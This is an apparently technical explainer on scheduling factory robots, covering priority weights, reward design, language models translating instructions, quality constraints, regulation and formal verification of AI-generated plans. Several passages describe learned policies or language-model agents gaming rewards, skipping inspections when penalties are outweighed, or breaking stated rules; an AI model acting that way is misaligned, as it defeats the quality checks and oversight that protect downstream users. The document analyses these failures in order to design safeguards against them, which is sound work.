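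*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) describes simulated tests of a planner called OATH with four robots and 25 tasks. In one comparison, a person changed the priority of a single task partway through. Total time and the number of robot steps varied much more than with fixed priorities, and in some cases the overhead was noticeably higher because robots abandoned their journeys and planned new ones. Each condition had only five runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A busy shift could also bring dozens of such changes instead of one.

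One protection is a freeze, under which the orchestrator doesn't change any job due to start within, say, the next five minutes. A rush job may then have to wait those five minutes. Another is a threshold, under which the orchestrator changes the plan only if this reduces weighted lateness by at least 20 points, equal to four minutes of a rush job's lateness. To set the threshold sensibly, an engineer needs a measure of how much a plan has changed. *On the comparison of plans* (2010) proposes such a measure of instability for machine scheduling.

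### Steering by hourly targets

An engineer can also steer an orchestrator by setting targets for a whole stream of work instead of a weight for each job. *Online Allocation of Throughput-Constrained Resources Using Proxy Assignments* (Hssaine, Topaloglu and van Ryzin, 2024) describes how Amazon does this in its warehouses. When a case of goods arrives, workers or machines may open it and sort the contents for different destinations. Managers set targets for the share of shipments each group of workers or machines should have opened by the end of each hour. An algorithm assigns each case as it arrives, and its calculation includes a penalty for drifting from the targets.

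At the end of each day, managers look at the handling cost and how far the work strayed from the targets. These measures conflict. An algorithm that always picks the cheapest option overloads some lines and leaves others idle, while one that follows the targets strictly may send cases to badly suited lines, since some machines, for instance, are built for heavier cases.

The targets are cumulative, and Hssaine and colleagues explain why with a small example. A line can process one case per period but receives two in the first. If each period had a separate target of one case, sending the line another case in the second period would meet the target exactly, even though the line would then have two cases to process and time for only one. With a cumulative target of two cases by the end of the second period, the line has already received its share, so the algorithm can leave it to clear the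 backlog.

Following targets one at a time can give a poor overall result, even when it seems sensible. In a worst case constructed by Hssaine and colleagues, the first target is to open nothing and the second is to have opened everything. Suppose 100 cases arrive in a day, half of them in the morning. An algorithm that looks only at the current target opens none before noon and all 50 in the afternoon, so it ends the day 50 short. If each opened case earns 1 point and each case of deviation from a target loses 2, its net score is −50. Opening all 100 cases misses the morning target but gives a net score of zero. The researchers' own algorithm looks ahead by making trial assignments for later periods, using the current case as a stand-in for future arrivals. In computer experiments on synthetic and retail data, it clearly outperformed two methods that dealt with one period at a time.

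In both examples, the measured target differs from what the manager wanted. The same can happen in a factory that judges its orchestrator by the share of racks delivered on time. Once a rack is late, further delay doesn't lower that share, so the orchestrator can leave the rack until last. The factory then reports a good on-time figure while a few racks sit in the aisle all shift, although the engineer wanted short waits.

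Ignoring a side effect can even worsen the result the target measures. Barnhart and colleagues compared their model, which accounts for congestion, with one that ignores it. Both maximised the number of items picked, but in computational experiments theirs achieved more than 10% higher throughput.

### Priorities inside a learned policy

With a learned policy, priorities come from the reward, which is the score the software receives for its choices during training. *Topology-Aware and Highly Generalizable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Retrieval* (2025), a study of retrieving goods from storage, gives a reward at every decision, equal to minus the lateness added at that step, because a single score at the end of a training run would give little indication of which of, say, 200 choices caused the delay. The rewards add up to minus the total lateness, so the aim is the same as if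 the policy were scored once on total lateness. The policy also gets a bonus of 100 if nothing is late.

With weights added to this scheme, "rush first" in the earlier two-job case would score 0 for the first ten minutes and −10 for the next ten. "Standard first" would score 0 in both periods and receive the bonus, so over many runs the policy should learn to prefer it.

The bonus can encourage the policy to gamble when journey times vary. Suppose one plan always ends 10 minutes late, while another has a 20% chance of being on time and an 80% chance of being 30 minutes late. The second plan is 24 minutes late on average, so without a bonus the policy would avoid it. With the bonus, its average reward is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 = −4, against −10 for the steady plan, so the policy would learn to choose the riskier plan even if the plant values predictability.

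Other rewards also favour some outcomes over others. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists several designs, including minus the number of jobs waiting at each step. That counts every job equally and can favour short ones, because finishing them shrinks the queue fastest. A long rush job therefore needs an explicit weight to get ahead. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026) describes rewards with an extra term, multiplied by a factor λ, for things like progress, machine use or reduced idle time. If the example plant gave half a point for every minute a robot is busy, an unnecessary 10-minute detour would earn 5 points, enough to outweigh 4 minutes' lateness on a standard job.

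Rewards with the same aim can produce different behaviour. *RESCHED* (2026) tried three reward formulas for a policy that shortens schedules in a job shop, where each product has its own route through the machines. All three produced a reasonable policy. The formula based on how much each choice changed the schedule's length did slightly better on some artificial problems than one based on an estimated lower limit for that length, but significantly worse on public benchmarks. The paper interprets this as overfitting, meaning the policy had adapted too closely to its artificial training data.

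When an engineer changes a job's weight in an optimiser, the change takes effect at the next calculation, but if the weight exists only in the reward used to train a policy, the policy must be retrained first. Developers can avoid this delay by giving the policy each job's weight as an input. The engineer then needs to know which weights the training covered, because a policy trained only on weights from 1 to 5 may respond unpredictably to a weight of 20.

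### From a spoken sentence to a weight

Language models can extract objectives and constraints from ordinary text and turn them into mathematical form. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this area. This is difficult on a factory floor because people leave so much unsaid. "Rush job first" could mean strict ranking or a weight of 5, and in the two-job case only strict ranking makes the standard job late. "Don't let the rework sit" could become a due date, an ageing weight or a hard limit on waiting time, and the person who said it may never have thought about which.

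*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* measured one part of this translation. A language model sorts each instruction into one of three types (new task, new obstacle or changed priority) and extracts details such as positions. For a changed priority, the OATH planner then adjusts the weight of the cluster of tasks concerned. The test used 90 written instructions, 30 of each type, some of them vague on purpose:

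| Type of instruction | Misread | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| New obstacle | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| Changed priority | 1 of 30 | 3.3% |
| New task | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| All | 7 of 90 | 7.8% |

The paper is inconsistent about which types the model confused, and these counts come from its detailed breakdown. The only priority instruction the model misread was "Something else probably needs to be handled now", which it took for a new task. A person might have done the same. When an instruction is this unclear, the system is meant to ask a question before acting.

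The 3.3% error rate reflects one error in 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 17%. The test also checked only whether the model recognised the type of instruction, not whether it picked the right task or a suitable weight. Because the planner adjusts a whole cluster, less urgent tasks near the urgent one may gain priority too. The laboratory trial with four small robots included a new obstacle and a new task but did not test a change in priority.

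A harder task is to have the language model write the whole scheduling problem for a solver. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) tested this in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on six invented problems modelled on industry. One was a machining workshop with 10 orders and the same objective as above, the sum of w × T. The models formulated this problem correctly in all 27 attempts, but their programs did not always run. None of the nine programs produced from a single request worked as written. Six of nine worked when an agent could consult the solver's documentation, and all nine worked when one agent formulated the problem and another wrote the code.

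The results were much worse for the two most complex problems, which involved vehicles and order picking in a warehouse. Even after the researchers corrected the coding errors, only 44.4% of the attempts at one and 14.8% at the other were right. Most failures were easy to notice, since 89 of the 104 programs that failed across all six problems stopped with an error message or gave unusable output. A wrong schedule that looks right would be more dangerous. Because the models worked from carefully written descriptions, with the figures in a database, Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues tested whether a model can state an objective, not whether it can judge how urgent a hurried engineer's request is. The two-agent method took about six minutes per attempt on average, which is acceptable for setting up a scheduling model but too slow for redirecting a robot.

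Language models can also produce the schedule themselves, without a solver, but the results are uneven. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (2025) gave 21 models a small scheduling problem from computing, described in plain language. Three found the best schedule, 12 came close, and six produced worse or inconsistent ones. *ReflecSched* (2025) examined how a small model, Qwen3-4B, reasoned about a simulated job shop. The model tended to default to doing the shortest job first, and it rejected a workable option because it treated a possible future event as one that had already happened.

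*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt consider language models promising for interpreting instructions, drafting rewards and slower planning. They generally favour policies trained for the task when decisions on the factory floor are frequent. They found no evidence so far that controllers built only on language models can match such policies where timing is strict and safety is at stake, though they don't rule it out.

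## Quality constraints: limits that a schedule may not trade away

The orchestrator may give up some of a priority to gain something else, whether the engineer entered it as a weight, a rank or a spoken sentence. A quality constraint is a condition on how the plant makes, moves or releases a part, and the orchestrator may not give up any of it. The condition must hold for the part to meet its specification, or for the plant to be able to show that it does. For example, "Line 2's racks first" is a priority because a late rack can still be a good one, while "No board ships without inspection" is a quality constraint because nobody knows whether an uninspected board is good.

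Quality constraints protect the part and whoever uses it later, while safety functions protect the people near a machine. The robot's own safety controller carries out a safety function within milliseconds, but a quality constraint belongs in the MES or the orchestrator, which usually has minutes to apply it. A breach of a quality constraint is also harder to notice. A protective stop leaves the robot standing still, but after a skipped inspection the line keeps running and a suspect board moves on with the good ones.

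Violating a quality constraint can cause as much harm as violating a safety constraint. A loose bolt on a brake caliper can kill a driver, but the tightening torque is a quality constraint because no worker in the plant is in danger and no safety controller monitors it. If a plant made only its safety functions absolute, its scheduler could accept a loose brake bolt whenever the gain elsewhere in the schedule outweighed the penalty.

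### Six kinds of limit

Line 2 of the example plant has limits of every common kind. The figures are invented.

| Kind | Example on line 2 | A plan that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified machine or tool | Only robot arms 1 and 2 have passed the trial run for placing the connector | Sending boards to arm 3 because it is free |
| Process window | The oven must bring the solder to between 235 and 250 °C | Speeding up the oven's belt to clear a backlog |
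| Order of steps | The electrical test comes before the protective coating, which covers the test points | Coating first because the tester is busy |
| Time limit between steps | A board must enter the oven within 60 minutes of receiving its solder paste, which dries out | Printing paste on 40 boards just before oven maintenance |
| Hold point | The first rack after a product change waits until the quality engineer releases it | Moving the rack to shipping to clear the aisle |
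| Traceability | Each board's record names its paste lot and the machines that worked on it | Mixing two lots on a rack that has one label |

A machine is qualified only in the condition in which it was tested. If a technician replaces arm 1's camera, the trial run no longer applies to arm 1, and the orchestrator should stop sending it boards until someone repeats the trial. The list of qualified machines needs a link to the maintenance records, because a fixed list would not reflect the change.

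When a process has to stay within a set window, a scheduling choice can also affect quality. For example, running a belt a third faster gives each board a quarter less time in the heat. If the orchestrator can change the belt speed, that setting needs its own upper limit.

Time limits are the hardest to schedule because waiting can break them. A board can wait for arm 1 without harm, but one with fresh paste ages as it waits. If the oven fails 10 minutes after the printer finishes 40 boards and the repair takes 90 minutes, the boards can't enter the oven until 100 minutes after printing, so no plan can meet the limit. The orchestrator can make this less likely by starting the printer only when the oven has a free slot. If it does happen, the 40 boards should go to the quality engineer as suspect, because extending the limit to 100 minutes for the night would only hide the problem.

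Traceability determines how many boards become suspect when a defect is found. Suppose a bad lot of solder paste went onto 80 boards, each rack holds 40 boards, and the rack label is the only record. If the orchestrator kept lots apart, the 80 boards fill two racks and only those boards are suspect. If it spread them over eight racks, with ten on each, all 320 boards on those racks are suspect.

### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

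Suppose the plant makes inspection a soft constraint, with a 50-point penalty for skipping it. A rush job with a weight of 5 would finish 12 minutes late with inspection and on time without it.

| Plan | Weighted lateness | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 5 × 12 = 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Skip inspection | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The optimiser is working as configured when it skips the inspection. The plant gave each minute of delay a weight of 5 and a skipped inspection a penalty of 50, so avoiding a delay of more than ten minutes takes priority over checking whether the boards work.

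Raising the penalty to 500 may not stop the optimiser from skipping inspections. It moves the break-even point for a single job to 100 minutes, but each inspection takes 40 minutes, and skipping one also brings forward every rack behind it. If three rush racks are waiting and all will be late, skipping one inspection saves 3 × 40 × 5 = 600 points, which is more than the penalty, so the optimiser skips it. If the departments then inflate their weights from 5 to 10, the saving doubles. The engineer who chose 500 would have no warning of this, because the penalty itself would not have changed.

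A penalty of a million points would outweigh almost any delay, but it can leave avoidable delays in the schedule. Solvers usually stop when they are within a small fraction of the best possible total, often 0.01%. If one breach is unavoidable and adds a million points, that fraction comes to 100 points, so the solver may stop at a plan that makes a rush job 20 minutes later than necessary.

The argument for replacing hard quality limits with penalties is that the optimiser can then always produce a plan. With hard constraints alone, it may find no permitted plan and return nothing. A better way to avoid this is to keep the quality limits hard but let any job run late or stay undone, with a penalty for each. A plan that respects inspection then nearly always exists, even if output is low. The rack waits in the queue, and the engineer receives an exception that identifies the limit holding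 it there. Time limits between steps still need separate treatment, because waiting can break them.

A learned policy can make the same trade if its reward only penalizes a breach. If training deducts 50 points for a skipped inspection and 5 for each minute of lateness, the policy will probably learn to skip an inspection when doing so avoids more than about ten minutes of delay. Developers can prevent this by removing forbidden choices from the policy's options before it picks one. Instructing a language-model agent to "never skip inspection" makes a breach less likely, but preventing one requires other software to check each plan before the robots carry it out.

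### How assignment changes the quality data

An orchestrator can respect every limit and still make quality harder to judge. For example, arms 1 and 2 on line 2 place the same connector, which must be within 0.10 mm of its intended position. On average, arm 1 places it 0.03 mm too far to the right and arm 2 places it 0.03 mm too far to the left, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm.

Quality engineers summarise such figures in a capability index, Cpk, which is the distance from the mean to the nearer tolerance limit divided by three standard deviations. An index of 1 means the nearer limit is three standard deviations from the mean. Car makers often ask for at least 1.33.

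| Data | Mean | Standard deviation | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | +0.03 mm | 0.02 mm | (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.06 = 1.17 |
| Arm 2 | −0.03 mm | 0.02 mm | (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.06 = 1.17 |
| Both arms, pooled equally | 0 | √(0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.036 mm | 0.10 / 0.108 = 0.92 |

(Some manuals call the pooled figure a performance index, Ppk, because it includes the differences between machines.)

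The connectors are the same in all three rows. If each arm's scatter follows a bell curve, about 230 connectors per million lie outside the tolerance. An engineer who assumed that the pooled index of 0.92 described a single bell curve would wrongly expect about 5,500, because the pooled measurements form two humps, one for each arm. The same mistake suggests the wrong repair, since the pooled data look like the work of one imprecise machine centered on the target, when the plant has two precise machines that are each slightly off target. Correcting each arm by 0.03 mm would raise its index to 1.67, but that requires knowing which arm placed each connector.

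Pooling the arms' measurements also makes drift harder to see. Suppose arm 1's mean shifts by another 0.02 mm, to +0.05 mm. That is one standard deviation for arm 1, and it raises the arm's defect rate from 230 to about 6,200 bad connectors per million. The pooled mean moves by only 0.01 mm, or 0.28 of the pooled standard deviation.

A control chart raises an alarm when a measurement lies more than three standard deviations from the usual mean. Pooling measurements from different arms delays that alarm. On average, a chart for arm 1 alone raises it after 44 of that arm's boards, while a pooled chart raises it after about 1,100 boards, half of them from arm 1. The pooled chart's alarm limits, ±0.108 mm, are wider than the tolerance, so every board that triggers its alarm is defective.

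The orchestrator's schedule can also make it look as if an arm has drifted. If the orchestrator sends 80% of the boards to arm 1 instead of half, because arm 1 is closer to the racks, the pooled mean moves from 0 to +0.018 mm. That is nearly twice the shift caused by the real fault, although both arms work as before. An engineer with only pooled data might spend a day looking for a mechanical cause when the schedule caused the shift. Each board therefore has to be traceable to the arm that placed its connector.

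There is less reason to record which of the 20 mobile robots carried each rack, because they don't touch the boards. However, a worn wheel can shake a rack hard enough to shift parts before the solder sets, and recording the robot takes little extra work because the fleet manager already stores which one made each journey.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, reports a similar failure in medicine manufacturing in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client used an AI tool to propose how serious each production incident was, and the quality team approved every proposal. When Bhandari's review sorted a few months of results by site, one site's incidents had all been rated medium or low, though some should have been rated high risk. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, so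 it scored incidents low when it found no words like "sterile". This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client and involved no robots, but it shows the same weakness in checking items one at a time, since each approval looked reasonable on its own.

### Release, rework, scrap and concession

When a board fails inspection, the orchestrator may take it to a locked shelf or the rework cell. Deciding what the board now is belongs to people with specific authority. The ISO 9000 family of quality standards distinguishes several outcomes that people on the floor tend to run together:

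| Decision | Meaning | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The part may go on to the next step or to the customer | The quality engineer, or a test with limits that the quality engineer approved |
| Rework | Further work makes the part meet its specification | The quality engineer, under an approved procedure |
| Repair | Further work makes the part usable, though it still doesn't meet its specification | The quality engineer, with the customer or the designer |
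| Scrap | Nobody may use the part for its original purpose | The quality engineer, often with production and purchasing |
| Concession | The part may be used although it doesn't meet its specification | The customer or the designer, at the plant's request |

An automatic tester that releases 1,000 boards a day applies a limit that a person set beforehand, so the orchestrator can move those boards on without asking anyone. That limit gives the orchestrator no basis for passing a board that measured even slightly outside it.

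Suppose arm 1 has placed 40 connectors 0.12 mm out of position, when the tolerance is 0.10 mm, and removing them would damage the boards. The quality engineer has the rack moved to the locked shelf and writes to the customer, giving the 40 serial numbers, the measured error, its likely effect and the cause. The customer's design engineer finds that the mating plug still fits at 0.15 mm and grants a concession for those 40 boards. The plant records the concession for each board and then releases them. If the plant had asked before making the boards, the permission would have been called a deviation permit, which usually covers a fixed quantity or period.

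The software should record the concession as a list of the 40 boards' serial numbers. Changing the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.12 mm would be quicker, but it would also pass every later board with the same error, which the customer never agreed to.

The engineer on shift can rarely make these quality decisions alone. If the rack fails inspection at three in the morning, it stays on the shelf until the quality engineer arrives, even if the customer's truck leaves at six. Plants separate the two roles because whoever is responsible for the shift's output has an incentive to accept 0.12 mm.

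### Cars, aircraft, medical devices and medicines

Industries differ mainly in who must agree before a plant uses a part that doesn't meet its specification. Several of their rules were under revision in late 2026.

| Industry | Rules in force | Accepting a nonconforming part | State of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | IATF 16949:2016 | The customer authorises use as it is, and approves any repair beforehand | Second edition planned for mid-2027 |
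| Aerospace | AS9100 Revision D (2016) and its regional equivalents | The design organisation approves; the customer must also agree if the part departs from the contract | IA9100 expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Medical devices (US) | FDA's quality system rule, with ISO 13485:2016 | An authorised person, whom the record names, with a justification and within the regulations | New rule in force since February 2026 |
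| Medicines (EU) | EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) | As a rule nobody, if a batch fails its authorised specification | Annex 22, on AI, still a draft |

The car and aerospace standards both build on ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. *ISO 9001:2026 Transition Center for Manufacturers*, a page by the software seller QMS2GO, lists 16 September 2026 as the new edition's date and 30 September 2029 as the deadline for certified companies to switch. According to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, the core framework stays the same.

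IATF 16949 comes from the International Automotive Task Force, a group of car makers and trade associations. The 2016 edition remains valid until the task force publishes its successor, according to the certification body Amtivo. Under one of its clauses, a supplier must get a concession or deviation permit before further processing if the product or the manufacturing process differs from what the customer approved. If the orchestrator sends boards to an arm outside the approved process, the plant therefore needs the customer's permission even if every connector lies within 0.01 mm of its target.

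IATF (2026) lists software quality among the five priorities for the second edition, but the planned changes concern embedded software, which runs inside a product or device, so they probably would not cover a plant's scheduling software. Another priority is making individual car makers' extra requirements easier to identify. That would help a supplier with three customers, whose orchestrator may need three sets of limits for what looks like the same part.

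In aerospace, a factory that makes a slightly thin bracket may not accept it without the designer's approval, because the designer knows which loads it has to carry. NASA adopted the AS9100 standard into its quality policy in 2005, as Plante notes in *Status of the Development of IA9100, Quality Management Systems* (2024). IA9100 will succeed AS9100 and replace the separate American, European and Asian designations. Lube (2026), in *What Aviation Suppliers Need to Know Now*, expects it to add requirements on information security and on human factors in the analysis of errors. The human factors requirements could matter where an engineer approved a bad assignment from a crowded screen.

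The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed its quality management rule for medical devices on 2 February 2026 and began using a new inspection process the same day. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) describes how the new version incorporates the international standard ISO 13485:2016. The standard allows concessions, but the manufacturer must justify and approve each one, meet the applicable regulations and record who authorised it, so an entry such as "the system accepted the part" would not be enough. Rework needs a documented procedure that takes account of possible harm to the product, so an orchestrator cannot send a device for rework again merely because the cell is free.

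Medicine manufacturing has the strictest release rules. In the EU, a Qualified Person, a named specialist with legally defined training, certifies every batch before release. For veterinary medicines, manufacturing requirements that were previously guidance became directly binding law on 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. In the United States, a company's quality unit approves or rejects each batch.

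The FDA applied that duty to AI in its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The company had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. Its quality unit had also failed to make sure someone reviewed batch records before release, as RAPS's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* reports. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) considers the letter's most consequential statement to be that an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

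Taken literally, "any output" would include every transport that an AI orchestrator assigns. If 20 robots each take a new job every 16 minutes, a shift produces 600 assignments, or one every 48 seconds. A person clearing them at that pace could hardly examine them. The letter dealt with documents, so it seems more natural to read the duty as covering only outputs that can affect the quality of a medicine. National Law Review asks whether companies may review less as a tool proves more reliable, and notes that without a clear answer, quality staff have little reason to try reviewing less, since they could be held responsible.

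The EU is preparing rules for trained models in *Annex 22*, a draft annex to the good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide. The European Commission developed the draft with PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates. The draft covers models used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It requires these models to be static, so that they do not keep learning in use, and deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. It rules out language models for critical applications.

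The annex doesn't mention scheduling, but it would apply differently to the three kinds of orchestrator. An optimiser with written rules has not learned from data, so it falls outside the annex and under the general rules for computerised systems. A learned policy could qualify if its developers freeze it and it always picks its highest-scoring option. A language-model agent could not make critical decisions. Fetching empty trays is not critical, but choosing which batch enters the filling line before its time limit expires arguably is, because a wrong choice ruins the medicine.

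Parts of the draft would address the pooling problem. Companies would divide their test data into subgroups where relevant, for example by site or equipment, and include every subgroup in the test. A model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the plant would first have to measure its current process. Companies would also have to assess whether to retest the model after any change to the model, the process or the physical objects that the model takes as input.

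The ban on language models may not remain in the final annex. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, in which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) saw support for allowing generative AI. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* announced a workshop on possible safeguards for 30 June and 1 July 2026. One question for the experts was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final text to the Commission. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft.

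The draft also treats human review as something that can fail. If a company tests a model less because a person uses its output to make the decision, the company must monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process. If a quality engineer approves 200 proposals in a row, the model may be good, or the engineer may have stopped reading the proposals. The plant could check by mixing in a few that it knows are wrong.

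## Checking the orchestrator's plans before robots carry them out

A language-model agent may plan to skip inspection even when told never to, so a plant can put a separate program between the orchestrator and the robots. The program checks each plan and passes it on only if it follows every rule. The rules must be written in a form that needs no interpretation.

### From a written rule to a machine check

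*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) describes every step in turning a written rule into a check, for robots that assemble products using plans from a language model. Here are the same steps for the example plant's rule "inspect before shipping".

The rule first has to be translated into events that the software can observe. Two are enough here: "inspect", when a rack passes inspection, and "ship", when a robot picks up that rack for the shipping dock. In the system of Lim and colleagues, a language model does this translation and labels each event with a process, product, resource, action and context, so that picking up part A at one printer is distinct from picking up part B at another.

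The events then go into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order in which things happen. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), it has operators for time, including F for "at some point", G for "at every point" and U for "until". The rule becomes:

¬ship U inspect

In words, there is no shipping until there has been an inspection. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a small model that is always in one of a few states and changes state when an event occurs:

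| State of the rule | After "inspect" | After "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| Open (at the start) | Satisfied | Broken |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Broken | Broken | Broken |

The plan becomes an automaton too. Suppose a finished rack stands in the buffer beside line 2. Robot 4 is to take it to inspection at 10:00 and bring it back by 10:50, and robot 9 is to take it to the shipping dock at 11:00. The scheduled times obey the rule, but nothing in the plan makes robot 9 wait for robot 4. If robot 4 is still on its charger at 11:00, robot 9 will pick up an uninspected rack.

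The checking program ignores timing and checks every order of events that the plan allows. Each trip can be not started, under way or finished, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, including some in which both robots would need the same rack. The program begins where neither trip has started, follows one sequence to its end, then returns to the last branch and tries the next, updating the rule's state at each step. It soon reaches a sequence in which robot 9 starts before robot 4 has finished, and the rule's state changes to "broken".

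The program then rejects the plan and returns the sequence that caused the breach. The repair is to make robot 9 wait until robot 4 finishes its trip. That leaves five possible combinations instead of nine, and the program finds no breach in any of them.

### Whether the formula means what the rule meant

A checking program compares the plan with the formula, and it will approve a bad plan if the formula is wrong. There are several plausible ways to write "inspect before shipping":

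| Formula | In words | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| F(inspect ∧ F ship) | Inspection happens, and shipping happens then or later | It passes a plan that ships the rack uninspected, fetches it back, inspects it and ships it again |
| ¬ship U inspect | No shipping until inspection, and inspection must happen | It rejects a plan that scraps a damaged rack without inspecting it |
| (¬ship U inspect) ∨ G ¬ship | No shipping until inspection, which may never happen | It passes a rack that failed, if "inspect" only means that the test has finished |

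The first pattern suits instructions that tell a robot what to do. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) uses it for an instruction to find a blue ball under a table, pick it up, go to a potted conifer and release the ball there. A chain of "at some point" operators puts those steps in order. The pattern is unsuitable for prohibitions because it requires certain things to happen without forbidding anything else.

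The third formula, with "inspect" defined as "passes inspection", comes close to what the quality engineer wants. But it still allows a rack to pass, go to the rework cell for a late change and then go straight to the dock, because the earlier pass satisfies the formula. The engineer has to add that a rack must pass again after every rework before it goes to the dock. Whoever writes the formula also has to decide whether it applies to each rack separately. With a single "inspect" event for the whole plant, once one rack passed, all the others could go to the dock without passing.

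All three formulas are well formed, so someone who knows only logic would not see these errors. A quality engineer would spot them if shown a few plans that each formula accepts and a few that it rejects, instead of the formula alone. Lim and colleagues assume that a domain expert has confirmed every formula, because they can't guarantee the language model's translation. They admit that this manual step is a bottleneck where the rules change often. Their results therefore measure how well plans obeyed correct formulas.

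### Finding a breach and repairing it

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 plan an assembly job in which two to four robots carry 3D-printed parts to a shared station. Each rule required either that one event come before another or that two events not happen at the same time. In the comparison runs, GPT-5 received the rules only as text. In the other runs, a checking program also examined each plan and returned any breaches for GPT-5 to repair, up to five times. Each scenario had twenty trials, and the figures describe plans before execution.

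| Robots, parts, rules | Rules kept by GPT-5 alone | Rules kept with check and repair | Average repair attempts | Combinations searched | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 170 | 0.10 s |
| 3, 4, 3 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 | 1,378 | 1.53 s |
| 4, 6, 4 | 50% | 86.25% | 3.9 | 14,618 | 25.46 s |

The percentages count rules, not plans. In the largest scenario, twenty trials with four rules each make 80 rule checks, of which 69 succeeded and 11 failed. Those 11 breaches could lie in as few as three plans or as many as eleven, so between 45% and 85% of the final plans were free of breaches. (The 75.93% is not a possible share of 60 rule checks. It fits 41 out of 54, so two trials may be missing from that figure.)

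The search covers every sequence in the model, so the remaining breaches come from the repair. GPT-5 received the faulty plan, the broken rule, the sequence that broke it and a list of available robots and actions, and had to correct the plan. A breach usually has several possible corrections. In the example plant, robot 9 could wait for robot 4, robot 4 could take the rack straight from inspection to the dock, or a third robot could do both trips in the right order. A repair can also cause a new breach. If robot 9 waits in the buffer's only bay, robot 4 cannot bring the rack back there.

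An ordinary program could make the most common repair, adding a missing dependency, without a language model. Lim and colleagues accept that this works in common cases. They chose a language model because a valid repair may depend on which robots are free and how far the work has progressed. A plant could reasonably try the ordinary program first and use the language model only if that fails.

Checking time is the other weak point. From the smallest scenario to the largest, it grew about 250-fold while the number of robots only doubled. Tasks that don't depend on each other can run in any order, so each one triples the number of combinations. Twenty robots with one independent task each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion combinations. The example plant makes a new assignment every 48 seconds, and checking already took 25 seconds with four robots. Lim and colleagues want to use methods that treat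 many combinations at once or check parts of the plant separately. A simpler shortcut works for some rules. For example, the rule that a rack must pass inspection before shipping depends only on the tasks that touch that rack, so the search can often leave out the other robots.

### When no plan passes

A plan that still breaks a rule after the last repair must not reach the robots, however good the rest of it is. The plant needs a default for such cases, and Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a clear one in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*. An optimiser, a set of rules or a language model may propose an assignment or a repair, but cannot write it into the shared record of who does what. A fixed program first checks the order of tasks, the robots' abilities, battery reserves, timing, shared equipment and any safety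 holds. If no proposal passes, the system commits to nothing new in that round. After a disturbance, it looks for a repair only among the affected tasks, and if it finds none, it marks them as blocked or deferred while the other robots carry on.

If the inspection station fails at 15:00 on the example plant's afternoon shift, every plan that ships line 2's racks breaks the rule. The orchestrator should hold those racks, keep serving lines 1 and 3 as far as there is room, and send the engineer an exception that contains the broken rule and the sequence the search found. A message with only "Plan rejected" would leave the engineer to rediscover the problem. Holding work can also do harm, because boards with fresh solder paste spoil while they wait. When the oven fails, the default must therefore also stop the printer that feeds it.

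Tang and colleagues also commit each approved change in a single step, because two proposals could otherwise each pass the check and still conflict. If robots 4 and 9 both request the last free bench in the rework cell, and the program checks both requests before recording either, it will approve both.

Tang and colleagues tested the design in a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks, from replenishment to inspection, rework and shipping. In five runs it finished all the work with no invalid assignments. Two published planning methods, which they rebuilt for the simulator, averaged about 200 and 133 invalid assignments per run. The checking program rejects the same kinds of error that the researchers counted, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. A separate test on a simulated construction site is more informative. Without the checking program, the system made an average of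 26.7 invalid commitments per run, although the number varied widely. Audited completion fell only from 92% to 90%, so a manager who watched output alone would hardly have noticed the difference.

The check took up most of the computing time in the construction tests, and the time it needed rose steeply with the size of the problem, as it did for Lim and colleagues. Tang and colleagues' proof that approved changes keep to the rules also depends on the shared record never showing conditions as better than they are. If the record shows a robot with 40% battery when it has 10%, the program will approve a trip that the robot cannot finish. Their experiments test the check but don't show how often it would reject a language model's proposals, because they name no language model as a source of proposals.

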